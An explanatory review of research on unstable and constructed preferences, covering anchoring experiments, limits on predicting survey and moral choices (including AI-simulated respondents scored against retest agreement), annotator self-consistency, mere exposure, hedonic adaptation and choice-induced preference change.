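If people construct a price when they need one, an irrelevant number might affect the result. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked whether each student would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number, which is effectively random. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. These are the average amounts for four of the products:

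| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low numbers. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the overall level of a person's valuations is arbitrary but the differences between them are sensible.

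The students may have known little about keyboards and wine, so the other experiments used unpleasant experiences that people could sample first. In one, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. One group was asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another was asked the same about 50 cents, and a third was not asked. They then named the payment they would need to listen to sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for an average of 60 cents and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds with real payments.

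In a version with ten times the stakes, the prices people asked for depended heavily on their first answer. People who started with the shortest sound asked for $3.78 for 100 seconds, $5.56 for 300 and $7.15 for 600. People who started with the longest asked for $5.16 for 600 seconds, $3.65 for 300 and $2.01 for 100. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, but the second group wanted less for 600 seconds than the first group wanted for 300.

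Ariely and colleagues also checked whether people were treating the suggested price as useful information. If they were, the order of several suggested prices should not have mattered. The researchers asked 44 people about three prices in turn, each with a different sound. Half went from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and half went in reverse. For the last sound, people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63, so the first price still affected their answers more than the latest one.

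The evidence is mixed on whether the arbitrariness comes only from converting dislike of the sound into money. When people ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the suggested price did not affect their rankings. But in the last experiment, people traded the sound against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, with no money involved, and the duration they considered first still affected their answers. To avoid the drink, they would put up with an average of 82 seconds of the sound if they had first considered one minute, and 162 seconds if they had first considered three. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, went further and argued that people sometimes do not even know whether an experience is good or bad.

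### Later evidence on anchors

Psychologists use the term "anchor" for a number that influences a later judgement in this way. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgements ranging from factual estimates to prices. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, and the difference remained large after corrections for publication bias. With a difference that size, a person given a high anchor would answer higher than a person given a low one about 72% of the time.

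This average is a poor guide to the social security experiment because the effects varied greatly. They were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had incentives to answer carefully, and both were true of the social security experiment. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also included a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that found a similar pattern for some of the conditions.

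Evidence for anchoring in prices alone is weaker than the original results suggested. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the effects as dependable for factual estimates but inconsistent for what people will pay. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of buying and selling prices and note that strong early results were followed by weaker and less consistent ones. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the social security procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In a large experiment in 2020, asking people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price did not affect their valuations.

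The evidence that people construct preferences when asked is stronger for reversals between choosing and pricing, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. These reversals persisted when sceptics tried hard to eliminate them. The evidence from random numbers is weaker, since seeing one probably does not triple what most people will pay for a keyboard.

### Why consistency does not prove a prior preference

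The experiments on arbitrary prices also raise an identification problem that does not depend on how strong anchors are. Suppose someone has no definite prices in mind but would pay somewhere from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. When asked whether she would buy the average wine at $25, she could go either way and happens to say yes. She will then say yes to the rare wine at $25 and name a higher price for it than for the average one. If she had said no, she might have named lower prices for both wines, and her answers would have been just as consistent.

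A person who remembers every earlier choice and makes each new one fit will never contradict herself, so she would get a perfect score on Afriat's index, which measures how consistent purchases are. An analyst who started recording after her first answer would find nothing wrong. If a thousand people settled on arbitrary prices and repeated them in three survey waves, Heise's three-wave method would give a reliability and a stability of 1. This stability would show only that people remember what they said.

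People can respond sensibly to price changes without having stable preferences. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose.

A researcher can detect an arbitrary starting point only by varying something before the first answer, as in the social security experiment. Even when the starting point is arbitrary, researchers can estimate some quantities. In the first experiment with sounds, people asked to be paid about 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. The ratios between these amounts were much the same whichever anchor people had seen. An analyst could use such data to predict how payments rise with the length of the sound, but not to decide how much compensation a noisy airport owes its neighbours.

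### Does practice uncover a preference or create one?

Plott responded to this evidence in the 1990s with the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives before they can act on them. On this view, people's answers are impulsive at first and come closer to what they really want with experience, so reversals in a one-hour experiment are not evidence against stable preferences. The market experiments that reduced reversals support this hypothesis, as do the several participants who corrected their answers once they saw that the answers conflicted.

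However, people may stop contradicting themselves after practice without having found a preference that was already there, because punishing inconsistency gives them a reason to pick any consistent set of answers. A better test is to start people at different points and see whether practice brings them to the same place. Ariely and colleagues did this in an auction where groups of six to eight people bid to be paid for listening to the sound. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but groups that had first considered 10 cents stayed far apart from groups that had first considered a dollar. The study had only 53 people and about 25 minutes of practice, so it is not decisive against Plott, but it does show that a market can make people agree on a price without bringing them to a common underlying value.

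The hypothesis also leaves open what to do about decisions that people rarely repeat. Most people buy few houses and choose few surgical treatments, so they may never reach the stage at which their choices are supposed to be reliable.

Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely asked in 1999 which part of experience makes preferences stable. Practice can mean seeing the options, choosing between them, or working through hard trade-offs, and these may have different effects. In 2008, On Amir and Jonathan Levav added the requirement that this stability carry over when the context changes. They had people choose repeatedly from sets of products, some of which included a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others. A decoy makes the choice easy because the option that beats it looks attractive by comparison. People who practised with decoys became consistent, but this did not carry over well to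 sets without them. People who had practised making trade-offs were more consistent in new contexts.

A shopper who always buys the middle-priced coffee may have learned how much quality is worth to them, or only to take the middle option. An analyst could tell which by changing the range of prices on the shelf. But practice could still have created a preference that carries over to new contexts, especially since making a choice can itself change how much a person likes the options.

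### Rankings that hold under every way of asking

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) rank options without addressing where preferences come from. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chose, such as the order of the options or a suggested price. One option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person picks the first under some conditions and the second under others, the two stay unranked.

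Pricing a bet can be treated as a series of choices between keeping it and selling it. The student with the two bets always chose the safer bet over the long shot, so that ranking stands. When naming prices, he would have kept the long shot rather than sell it for 475 points, but Tversky and colleagues' results make it likely that he would take the 475 points in a direct choice. If so, the long shot and 475 points are unranked, and the analyst can give only a range for what the long shot is worth to him.

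This is an honest way to report an answer that depends on the question, and it prevents analysts from quietly picking the method that gives the result they want. The drawback is that each new way of asking can only remove comparisons from the ranking, and those removed may be the ones people disagree about. In the road safety problem, if individuals changed their preference between methods as often as the separate groups differed, most people would have no ranking of the two programmes.

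Response noise makes this worse. Under the logistic choice model, a person whose utilities for two options differ by 3 picks the better one about 95% of the time. Over 20 occasions, they have only a little over a one-in-three chance of never picking the worse one. Applied literally, the rule would discard most strong preferences if the analyst watched for long enough, so the analyst has to decide how many exceptions to treat as errors. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices made under a misunderstanding, but the analyst cannot identify those from the choices alone.

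## How instability limits the prediction of choices

An analyst who cannot tell why a person's answers vary can still try to predict the next one. Researchers now use AI models to predict how particular people will answer surveys, and they often compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. A good enough model can exceed this repeat rate, so the rate is not an upper limit on accuracy, even though people would seem to know their own answers best.

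### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a researcher asks a canteen customer on many different days whether they want a burger. The customer says yes 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers agree if both are yes or both are no, which has a probability of

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

If a customer says yes 90% of the time, a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. No model can do better without information about the particular day, such as how hungry the customer is. Predicting that the customer will repeat an earlier answer is less accurate, because one time in ten that earlier answer was no.

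The same reasoning works for questions with more options. If the customer gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{retest agreement} = \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i = \text{ceiling}$$

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the retest agreement and call the result normalized accuracy. The last column shows what a perfect model would score on yes-or-no questions.

| Chance of the usual answer (ceiling) | Two answers agree | Normalized accuracy of a perfect model |
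|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 1.15 |
| 70% | 58% | 1.21 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.18 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 1.05 |

A model with a normalized score of 1 can therefore still be below the ceiling. In the burger example, a model that is right 82% of the time would score 1 but be 8 percentage points below the ceiling.

An analyst cannot work out the highest possible prediction accuracy from retest agreement alone. Suppose people give their usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers to the same question then agree 82% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 90%. If people instead always answer 64% of the questions the same way and flip a coin for the other 36%, two answers still agree 82% of the time, but the best possible accuracy falls to 82% because no model can predict a coin flip. Agreement of 82% is compatible with any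 ceiling between these two values. Asking a third time would not help, since all three answers would match 73% of the time in both cases. A fourth answer would start to distinguish the cases, since all four would match 66% of the time in the first and 69% in the second.

All this assumes that people answer afresh each time. If a customer picks one of two options at random on the first day and then repeats the answer from memory, the retest agreement is 100%, although nobody could have predicted the first answer with more than 50% accuracy. Memory can thus push the retest agreement above the ceiling.

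Agreement between different people is not an upper limit on prediction accuracy either. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) measured how often people agreed when labelling the grammar of the same sentences, and found that the accuracy of the best programs of the time already matched or exceeded that rate.

### Simulated people scored against their own retests

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, who then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, everyone repeated the surveys and games. For each person, a language model used the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers or both to predict the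 answers the researchers had held back.

An earlier version of the study reported that the interview simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, that figure is normalized, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and put the raw figures first. The table gives their results for 150 survey questions. In the last column, 0% is the score for always guessing the sample's most common answer, and 100% is the retest agreement.

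| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalized | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
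| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Normalized scores make weak predictions look good. Predicting the same answer for everybody scores 0.75, so a score of 0.88 is only about halfway between that and 1, the score for predicting people's answers from their own retest.

The distance to the real ceiling is even larger, though nobody knows by how much. People repeated their answers to the yes-or-no questions 88.4% of the time. If they answered afresh each time, the ceiling is between 88.4% and 93.8%. The trained model got 86.1% right, so it may be anywhere from 2.3 to 7.7 points below the ceiling.

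Averaging normalized scores can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. On the personality test, the combined simulation's trait scores correlated with people's own at 0.86, while people's retest scores correlated with their original ones at 0.95. The normalized score was still 1.00, probably because it averages a separate ratio for each person. If someone's own two profiles correlate at only 0.4 and the simulation reaches 0.8, that person's ratio is 2, and a few such ratios can offset lower ones among everyone else.

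Instability also limits correlations across people. On questions with ordered answers, people's retest correlation was 0.76, and the combined simulation correlated with their answers at 0.64. A model with no noise of its own could reach a correlation of at most 0.87, the square root of 0.76, because only the people's answers would be noisy. Measured against that limit, the simulation scores about 0.74, the corrected figure that Park and colleagues report. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 instead gives 0.84, but that treats both sets of answers as noisy.

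When people's choices vary, predicting them conflicts with imitating them. A perfect copy of the burger customer would also say no one time in ten, but generally on different days, so its answers would match the customer's only 82% of the time. A model that always says yes would match 90% of the time. When the researchers ran 200 of the interview simulations twice, the two runs gave the same survey answer 96% of the time, whereas the people repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

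This partly explains why simulated people are more alike than real ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations had similar average scores to the people they represented on two scales of thinking style, but varied less from person to person, and suggested that they drift towards the language model's own average. Some of the missing variety may be response noise that a good predictor leaves out. In Park and colleagues' data, the combined simulation's answers varied 87% as much as people's, and an ordinary statistical predictor's varied 85% as much. The figure for the demographic simulation was only 70%, which is harder to explain by the absence of noise.

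When scored against people's second set of answers instead of their first, the combined simulation's accuracy dropped from 72.8% to 70.7% and the survey simulation's from 69.3% to 67.7%, but the demographic simulation's barely changed. Survey answers from the same session may reflect the person's mood or way of using the scales that day, which would make them better at predicting that day's other answers than answers given two weeks later. Real changes of opinion over the two weeks would have the same effect.

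Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published a similar dataset that other researchers can use. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves with over 500 questions. The last wave repeated 88 questions from a pricing study and 16 classic experiments on judgement. For a numerical question, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between an answer and the person's first answer, as a share of the possible range. Close answers get partial credit, so random guessing scores 59.2%. The simulations scored 71.7% and people's own retests 81.7%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds simulations from existing socio-economic surveys, reports the simulations' result as 0.72, or 0.88 when normalized by dividing by the retest score. Random guessing would have a normalized score of 0.72, and the simulations covered 56% of the difference between the guessing and retest scores.

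Much of the remaining error does not come from unstable answers. One question in the dataset asks whether people would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused in both waves, but only 4% of the simulations did.

Noise does not explain the poor results on Park and colleagues' money games either. Within each game, the interview simulation's choices correlated with people's choices at only 0.11, or 0.19 after correcting for noise. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people on one question from correlations across one person's answers to many questions. On the second kind, the interview simulation reached 0.48 for the games and the demographic simulation 0.56. These higher figures mostly reflect which games lead nearly everyone to give more, which does not help distinguish a generous person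 from a selfish one.

### Choosing between the same kidney patients again

The surveys above repeat each question once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions up to ten times and examined how inconsistency in their answers affected AI models trained on them. Participants saw pairs of invented patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the years of life they would gain from the transplant, their number of dependents, their drinking and their criminal record.

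Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognize the repeats. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient, and in the hardest two, four features favoured each.

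The researchers define a person's response stability for a scenario as

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the scenario}}$$

The paper's formula for response stability gives the share of a person's answers that match their usual answer, although one sentence in the paper describes it as the share that deviate. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Response stability is an estimate of the accuracy ceiling, since a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right that often. The estimate is somewhat too high, because the analyst picks the usual answer after seeing the results. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would on average have a stability of 66% after six showings and 62% after ten.

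A second measure, model stability, uses all 60 comparisons. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the person's choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected the share on which they agreed, $p_{\text{obs}}$, for the share expected by chance, $p_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

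If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (a correlation of −0.12).

The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Usual answers | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
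| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and shifted their weights a lot |

They then trained AI models to predict choices. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points, but this model made more errors in every group than the individual models did. Ignoring individual differences increases errors most for people whose choices an individual model could have predicted well.

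For the least stable group, predictions also got worse with time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the comparisons that followed. Error grew significantly with distance from the training data when they trained on the first, third or fourth session. When they trained on the second, the growth was just short of significant. Error grew less in the other groups.

### Is the instability more than noise?

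Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are more than random noise, because stability was lower for scenarios a person found difficult and for people who used more features or took longer to answer. However, a fixed preference with noise would produce much the same pattern. The paper measures difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are, and under the logistic choice model people switch more often when two options have similar utilities. Close choices also tend to take longer.

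The measure of difficulty also depends on noise. It uses weights from a logistic model of the person's own choices, and someone who chooses more randomly gets smaller weights. The two patients' scores are then closer together throughout, so that person appears to find every scenario difficult. Random choices can also make a fitted model spread its weight over features that the person ignores.

The same applies to the 16-point difference in error. If one group gave its usual answer 95% of the time and another 80%, the error rates of even perfect models would differ by 15 points between the groups, even if neither group's preferences changed. The large shifts of weight in the least stable group are also weak evidence. The researchers add up the squared changes from session to session, and this total can only rise, even if only estimation error moves the weights.

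*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how large that estimation error can be. They asked people similar kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. They also invented a perfectly consistent decision-maker who followed a fixed list of rules in each experiment. In the second experiment, it always gave the kidney to the patient with the longer wait, then used dependents to break ties, and so on down the list. The first experiment used a different list. For both the real participants and the invented decision-maker, they fitted a separate model to the choices in each session.

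| Average agreement between logistic models | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| One person's separate sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| The consistent rule's separate sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Models fitted to choices that followed a fixed rule still disagreed about 10% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to identify the rule precisely. That is over 60% of the disagreement between models of a real person's sessions. Keswani and colleagues also fitted their models to 60 choices per session, and their correction for chance agreement does not remove this error. A better comparison would use simulated people with fixed weights and logistic noise, since weights are harder to estimate from noisy answers than from answers that follow a strict rule.

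Boerstler and colleagues' results on individual questions match what a fixed preference with noise would produce. When nearly everyone chose the same patient, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three divisive scenarios in the second experiment, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). The researchers had rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, so noisy people's smaller weights cannot explain that correlation.

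People's answers seem to have been noisy because they were undecided between two similar patients, not because they were careless. They took longer over their unusual answers, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one scenario. The second experiment also asked them to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

Constant noise does not explain three other results in Keswani and colleagues' data: session models agreed less as time passed, people came to rely on fewer features, and a model's error grew with the age of its training data. These results suggest that something changed within two weeks, at least for some people. The researchers acknowledge that the change could have been fatigue, with tired people looking only at the features that matter most, or a preference that settled as people practised.

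Training models on the last session and predicting the earlier ones could separate these explanations. If people's priorities had shifted, error should also grow as the models predict sessions further back. If people had only become tired and erratic, their earlier choices should be easier to predict. Training methods that favour recent answers would help with a real shift, but would discard good data if the later answers were only noisier. Choice data alone are not enough to decide which answer a system ought to follow.

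### Annotators who contradict their own labels

Much of the data used to train AI models comes from annotators, people who label texts or compare answers. They contradict themselves too, and how often depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the expert had no record of the earlier decisions but chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. Grammar has rules that settle most cases, and the expert was correcting a program's suggestions, which may have made the labels more consistent.

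More subjective tasks give much lower figures. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts, and labelled some texts both before and after a long period of practice. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the others), while agreement between annotators was about 0.32. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, removing each person's own inconsistency would raise the agreement between people to about 0.73. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from this inconsistency. Some of the inconsistency was probably learning, because annotators who learned from practice would change some of their labels.

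In the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, including many on which they had at first disagreed widely. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. Fixed opinions with a constant amount of noise cannot normally produce this, because two people's shared opinions cannot be more consistent than each person's own. However, choosing texts for disagreement also selects first scores with unusually large errors, so the second scores would be closer together even if nobody's opinion had changed.

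Changes in labels can also follow a pattern that agreement rates don't show. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares one reader's annotations of the same myths, made months apart. The reader divided the stories in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently. The labels came in much the same order in both readings, but started one step apart. Comparing the labels segment by segment would therefore produce a long run of contradictions, even though the reader had mostly just changed where the sequence began.

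## How experience changes what people want

Asking people the same question twice can show that their answers have changed, but seldom why. To find a cause, a researcher has to control what happens to people between the two answers or find a natural experiment. Most of this research is about four kinds of experience: seeing something often, growing used to it, choosing it, and consuming it regularly.

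### Repeated exposure

Robert Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that people come to like something more simply because they encounter it repeatedly. Consistent with this idea, when American high-school students rated seven vegetables, the order of their ratings almost matched the order of the quantities farmers grew (a rank correlation of 0.96). But the correlation may instead arise because farmers grow more of the vegetables people like.

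Zajonc controlled exposure to test whether it was a cause of liking or an effect. Seventy-two people practised pronouncing invented seven-letter words that the experimenter said were foreign. Each person saw some words once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The experimenter then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad the meaning of each was, along with those of two words they had never seen. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If exposure made no difference, that would happen about once in 4,096 experiments. The words shown often differed from person to person, so a word's pleasant sound could not explain the result by itself.

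Practice also made the frequent words easier to pronounce, which could have explained their better ratings. In a second experiment, people only looked at made-up Chinese-style characters, for about two seconds at a time, and 11 of the 12 characters still got better ratings when people had seen them more often.

The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling had about the same effect. Under that rule, seeing a word ten more times after 1,000 exposures would have less than half a percent of the effect of going from one exposure to ten. Exposure should therefore matter most for new things, like those used in the experiments, and much less for burgers when a canteen customer has already seen thousands of them.

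Zajonc's participants rated what the words meant, but many later experiments measured liking directly. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. The effect was stronger when people did not recognize what they had seen, which makes it unlikely that they were guessing what the experimenter wanted. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with pictures of fictitious products. Each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised their rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the proportions were.

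The effect cannot continue at that rate, since 30 exposures would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with exposure at first and later falls. A simple curve with this shape, for $n$ exposures, is

$$\text{change in liking} = 0.2n - 0.005n^2$$

The first number matches the product pictures, and the second is invented for illustration. With these values, liking peaks at 2 points above its starting level after 20 exposures and returns to where it started after 40. An analyst who saw only the first ten exposures would see liking rise steadily and could easily predict the wrong direction for the next thirty.

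The meta-analysis found that liking rose and then fell for pictures and other visual material, but not for sounds in general. Attention may be part of the reason. In one experiment with music, people who listened closely to realistic pieces liked them more at first and less later, while people who heard them in the background showed little or no rise and fall. Measures of exposure should therefore include whether people were paying attention, as well as how often something was presented.

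### Enjoyment that fades

People also grow used to things they already like, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. The term is best known from research on happiness after major life events, but enjoyment can fade within a minute. Curmei and colleagues collect several experiments in which people rated their enjoyment on a 100-point scale.

| What people rated | Period | Fall in enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
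| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 points |
| A painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 points |
| Images from a web search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
| A sticker they had chosen | Three days | 4.5 points |

These falls are large for such short periods, but they are probably not changes in preference. If enjoyment of a song kept falling by 15 points every 50 seconds, a song that started at 80 would reach zero in under five minutes. People still enjoy albums they have played many times, so the fall must slow down or reverse when the music stops. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found in 2008 that even a short break can restore some of the enjoyment of a pleasant experience, which suggests that much of the fading is temporary.

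People can enjoy their options less without ranking them differently. If someone tires of every song at the same speed, their favourite stays their favourite. In practice, people tire of the song they are playing and not of the others, so they switch for a while and come back. In choice data, this makes a person less likely to pick an option just after having it. An analyst who saw only the switch might conclude that the person had permanently stopped liking the song.

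To show that adaptation causes lasting change, a study would have to measure people again after a long break and compare how much they like the things they consumed with how much they like similar things they didn't. The sticker experiment comes closest in length, but it covered only three days, and people may have used the scale differently the second time.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

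In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and repeated the result for over fifty years. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something with good points in favour of something with flaws. Liking the chosen item more and the other one less relieves it. A rival explanation is that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose.

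In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the experiment can produce the same result when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a group of canteen customers all give the salad and the burger a 6. The ratings are noisy, and in fact half the customers like the salad one point more and half like the burger one point more. In the choice that follows, 80% of them pick the dish they really prefer. When they rate the dishes again, the noise is different and averages out. The dish that a customer chose is then ahead by an average of

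$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

points. Before the choice the two dishes were level, so the customers seem to have talked themselves into liking what they picked. But the choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

In one experiment, researchers found three stickers that a four-year-old seemed to like equally, let the child choose between A and B, and then offered the rejected sticker, B, against C. The children took B only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting B had made them like it less. They had wrongly assumed that a child with unchanged preferences would take B half the time. If a child likes the three stickers even slightly differently, there are six possible rankings, and choosing A over B makes three of them unlikely. Of the other three (ABC, ACB and CAB), only ABC puts B above C, so a child whose preferences never change would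 take B about a third of the time.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Let $D$ be the salad's lead over the burger in the first ratings and $G$ its lead in the second. The spread is

$$\text{spread} = \begin{cases} G - D & \text{if the person chose the salad} \\ D - G & \text{if the person chose the burger} \end{cases}$$

People who choose the salad tend to like it more than people who choose the burger do. If $D$ is the average of $G$ over everyone, then $G$ is on average above $D$ among those who choose the salad and below $D$ among those who choose the burger. The spread is therefore positive in both groups.

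The weak step is the assumption that $G$ averages $D$. If an experimenter picks two dishes because someone rated them far apart, noise probably exaggerated the gap, and the second ratings will tend to be closer together. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed with a counterexample that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose everyone in the canteen rates the salad 2 points higher but really likes it only 1 point more, and 80% choose it. The spread is −1 for those who choose the salad and +1 for the other 20%, so the average is −0.6.

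Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal, and they agree that the classic design is flawed. They argue that decades of positive results are still informative because the bias can go either way. This is only partly reassuring because dissonance researchers usually offer people two items with similar ratings, since those choices are the hardest, and the false spread is positive for such pairs in Alós-Ferrer and Shi's simulations.

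The bias can even reproduce the more detailed predictions of dissonance theory. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. As the theory predicts, hard choices produced a clear spread and easy ones hardly any. Also as predicted, the spread came mostly from lower ratings of the rejected item when both items were attractive, and from higher ratings of the chosen item when both were unattractive.

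### What corrected experiments find

One way to correct for the bias is to measure it. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints, and later choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before ranking the prints again, and half chose afterwards. Among the students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks. Among those who chose after it, the prints moved apart by 1.75 ranks, although these students had not yet chosen and did not know they would. Only the difference of 0.45 ranks could be an effect of choosing, and it was not significant.

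The students in that study made 12 choices and expected only one to count, so they may not have cared enough to feel any dissonance. In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 ranks when they chose before the second ranking and 0.94 when they chose after it. The one-rank difference has a margin of error of slightly more than one rank, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

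Another solution is to let people believe they have chosen when they haven't. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second. They were actually shown a meaningless string of letters, so their choices could not reflect their tastes. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked still rose afterwards, but did not change when a computer openly made the choice. The result was statistically significant only by a lenient test.

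Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people. They found an average effect of 0.40 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change how people rate things, but perhaps only two thirds as much as psychologists used to think.

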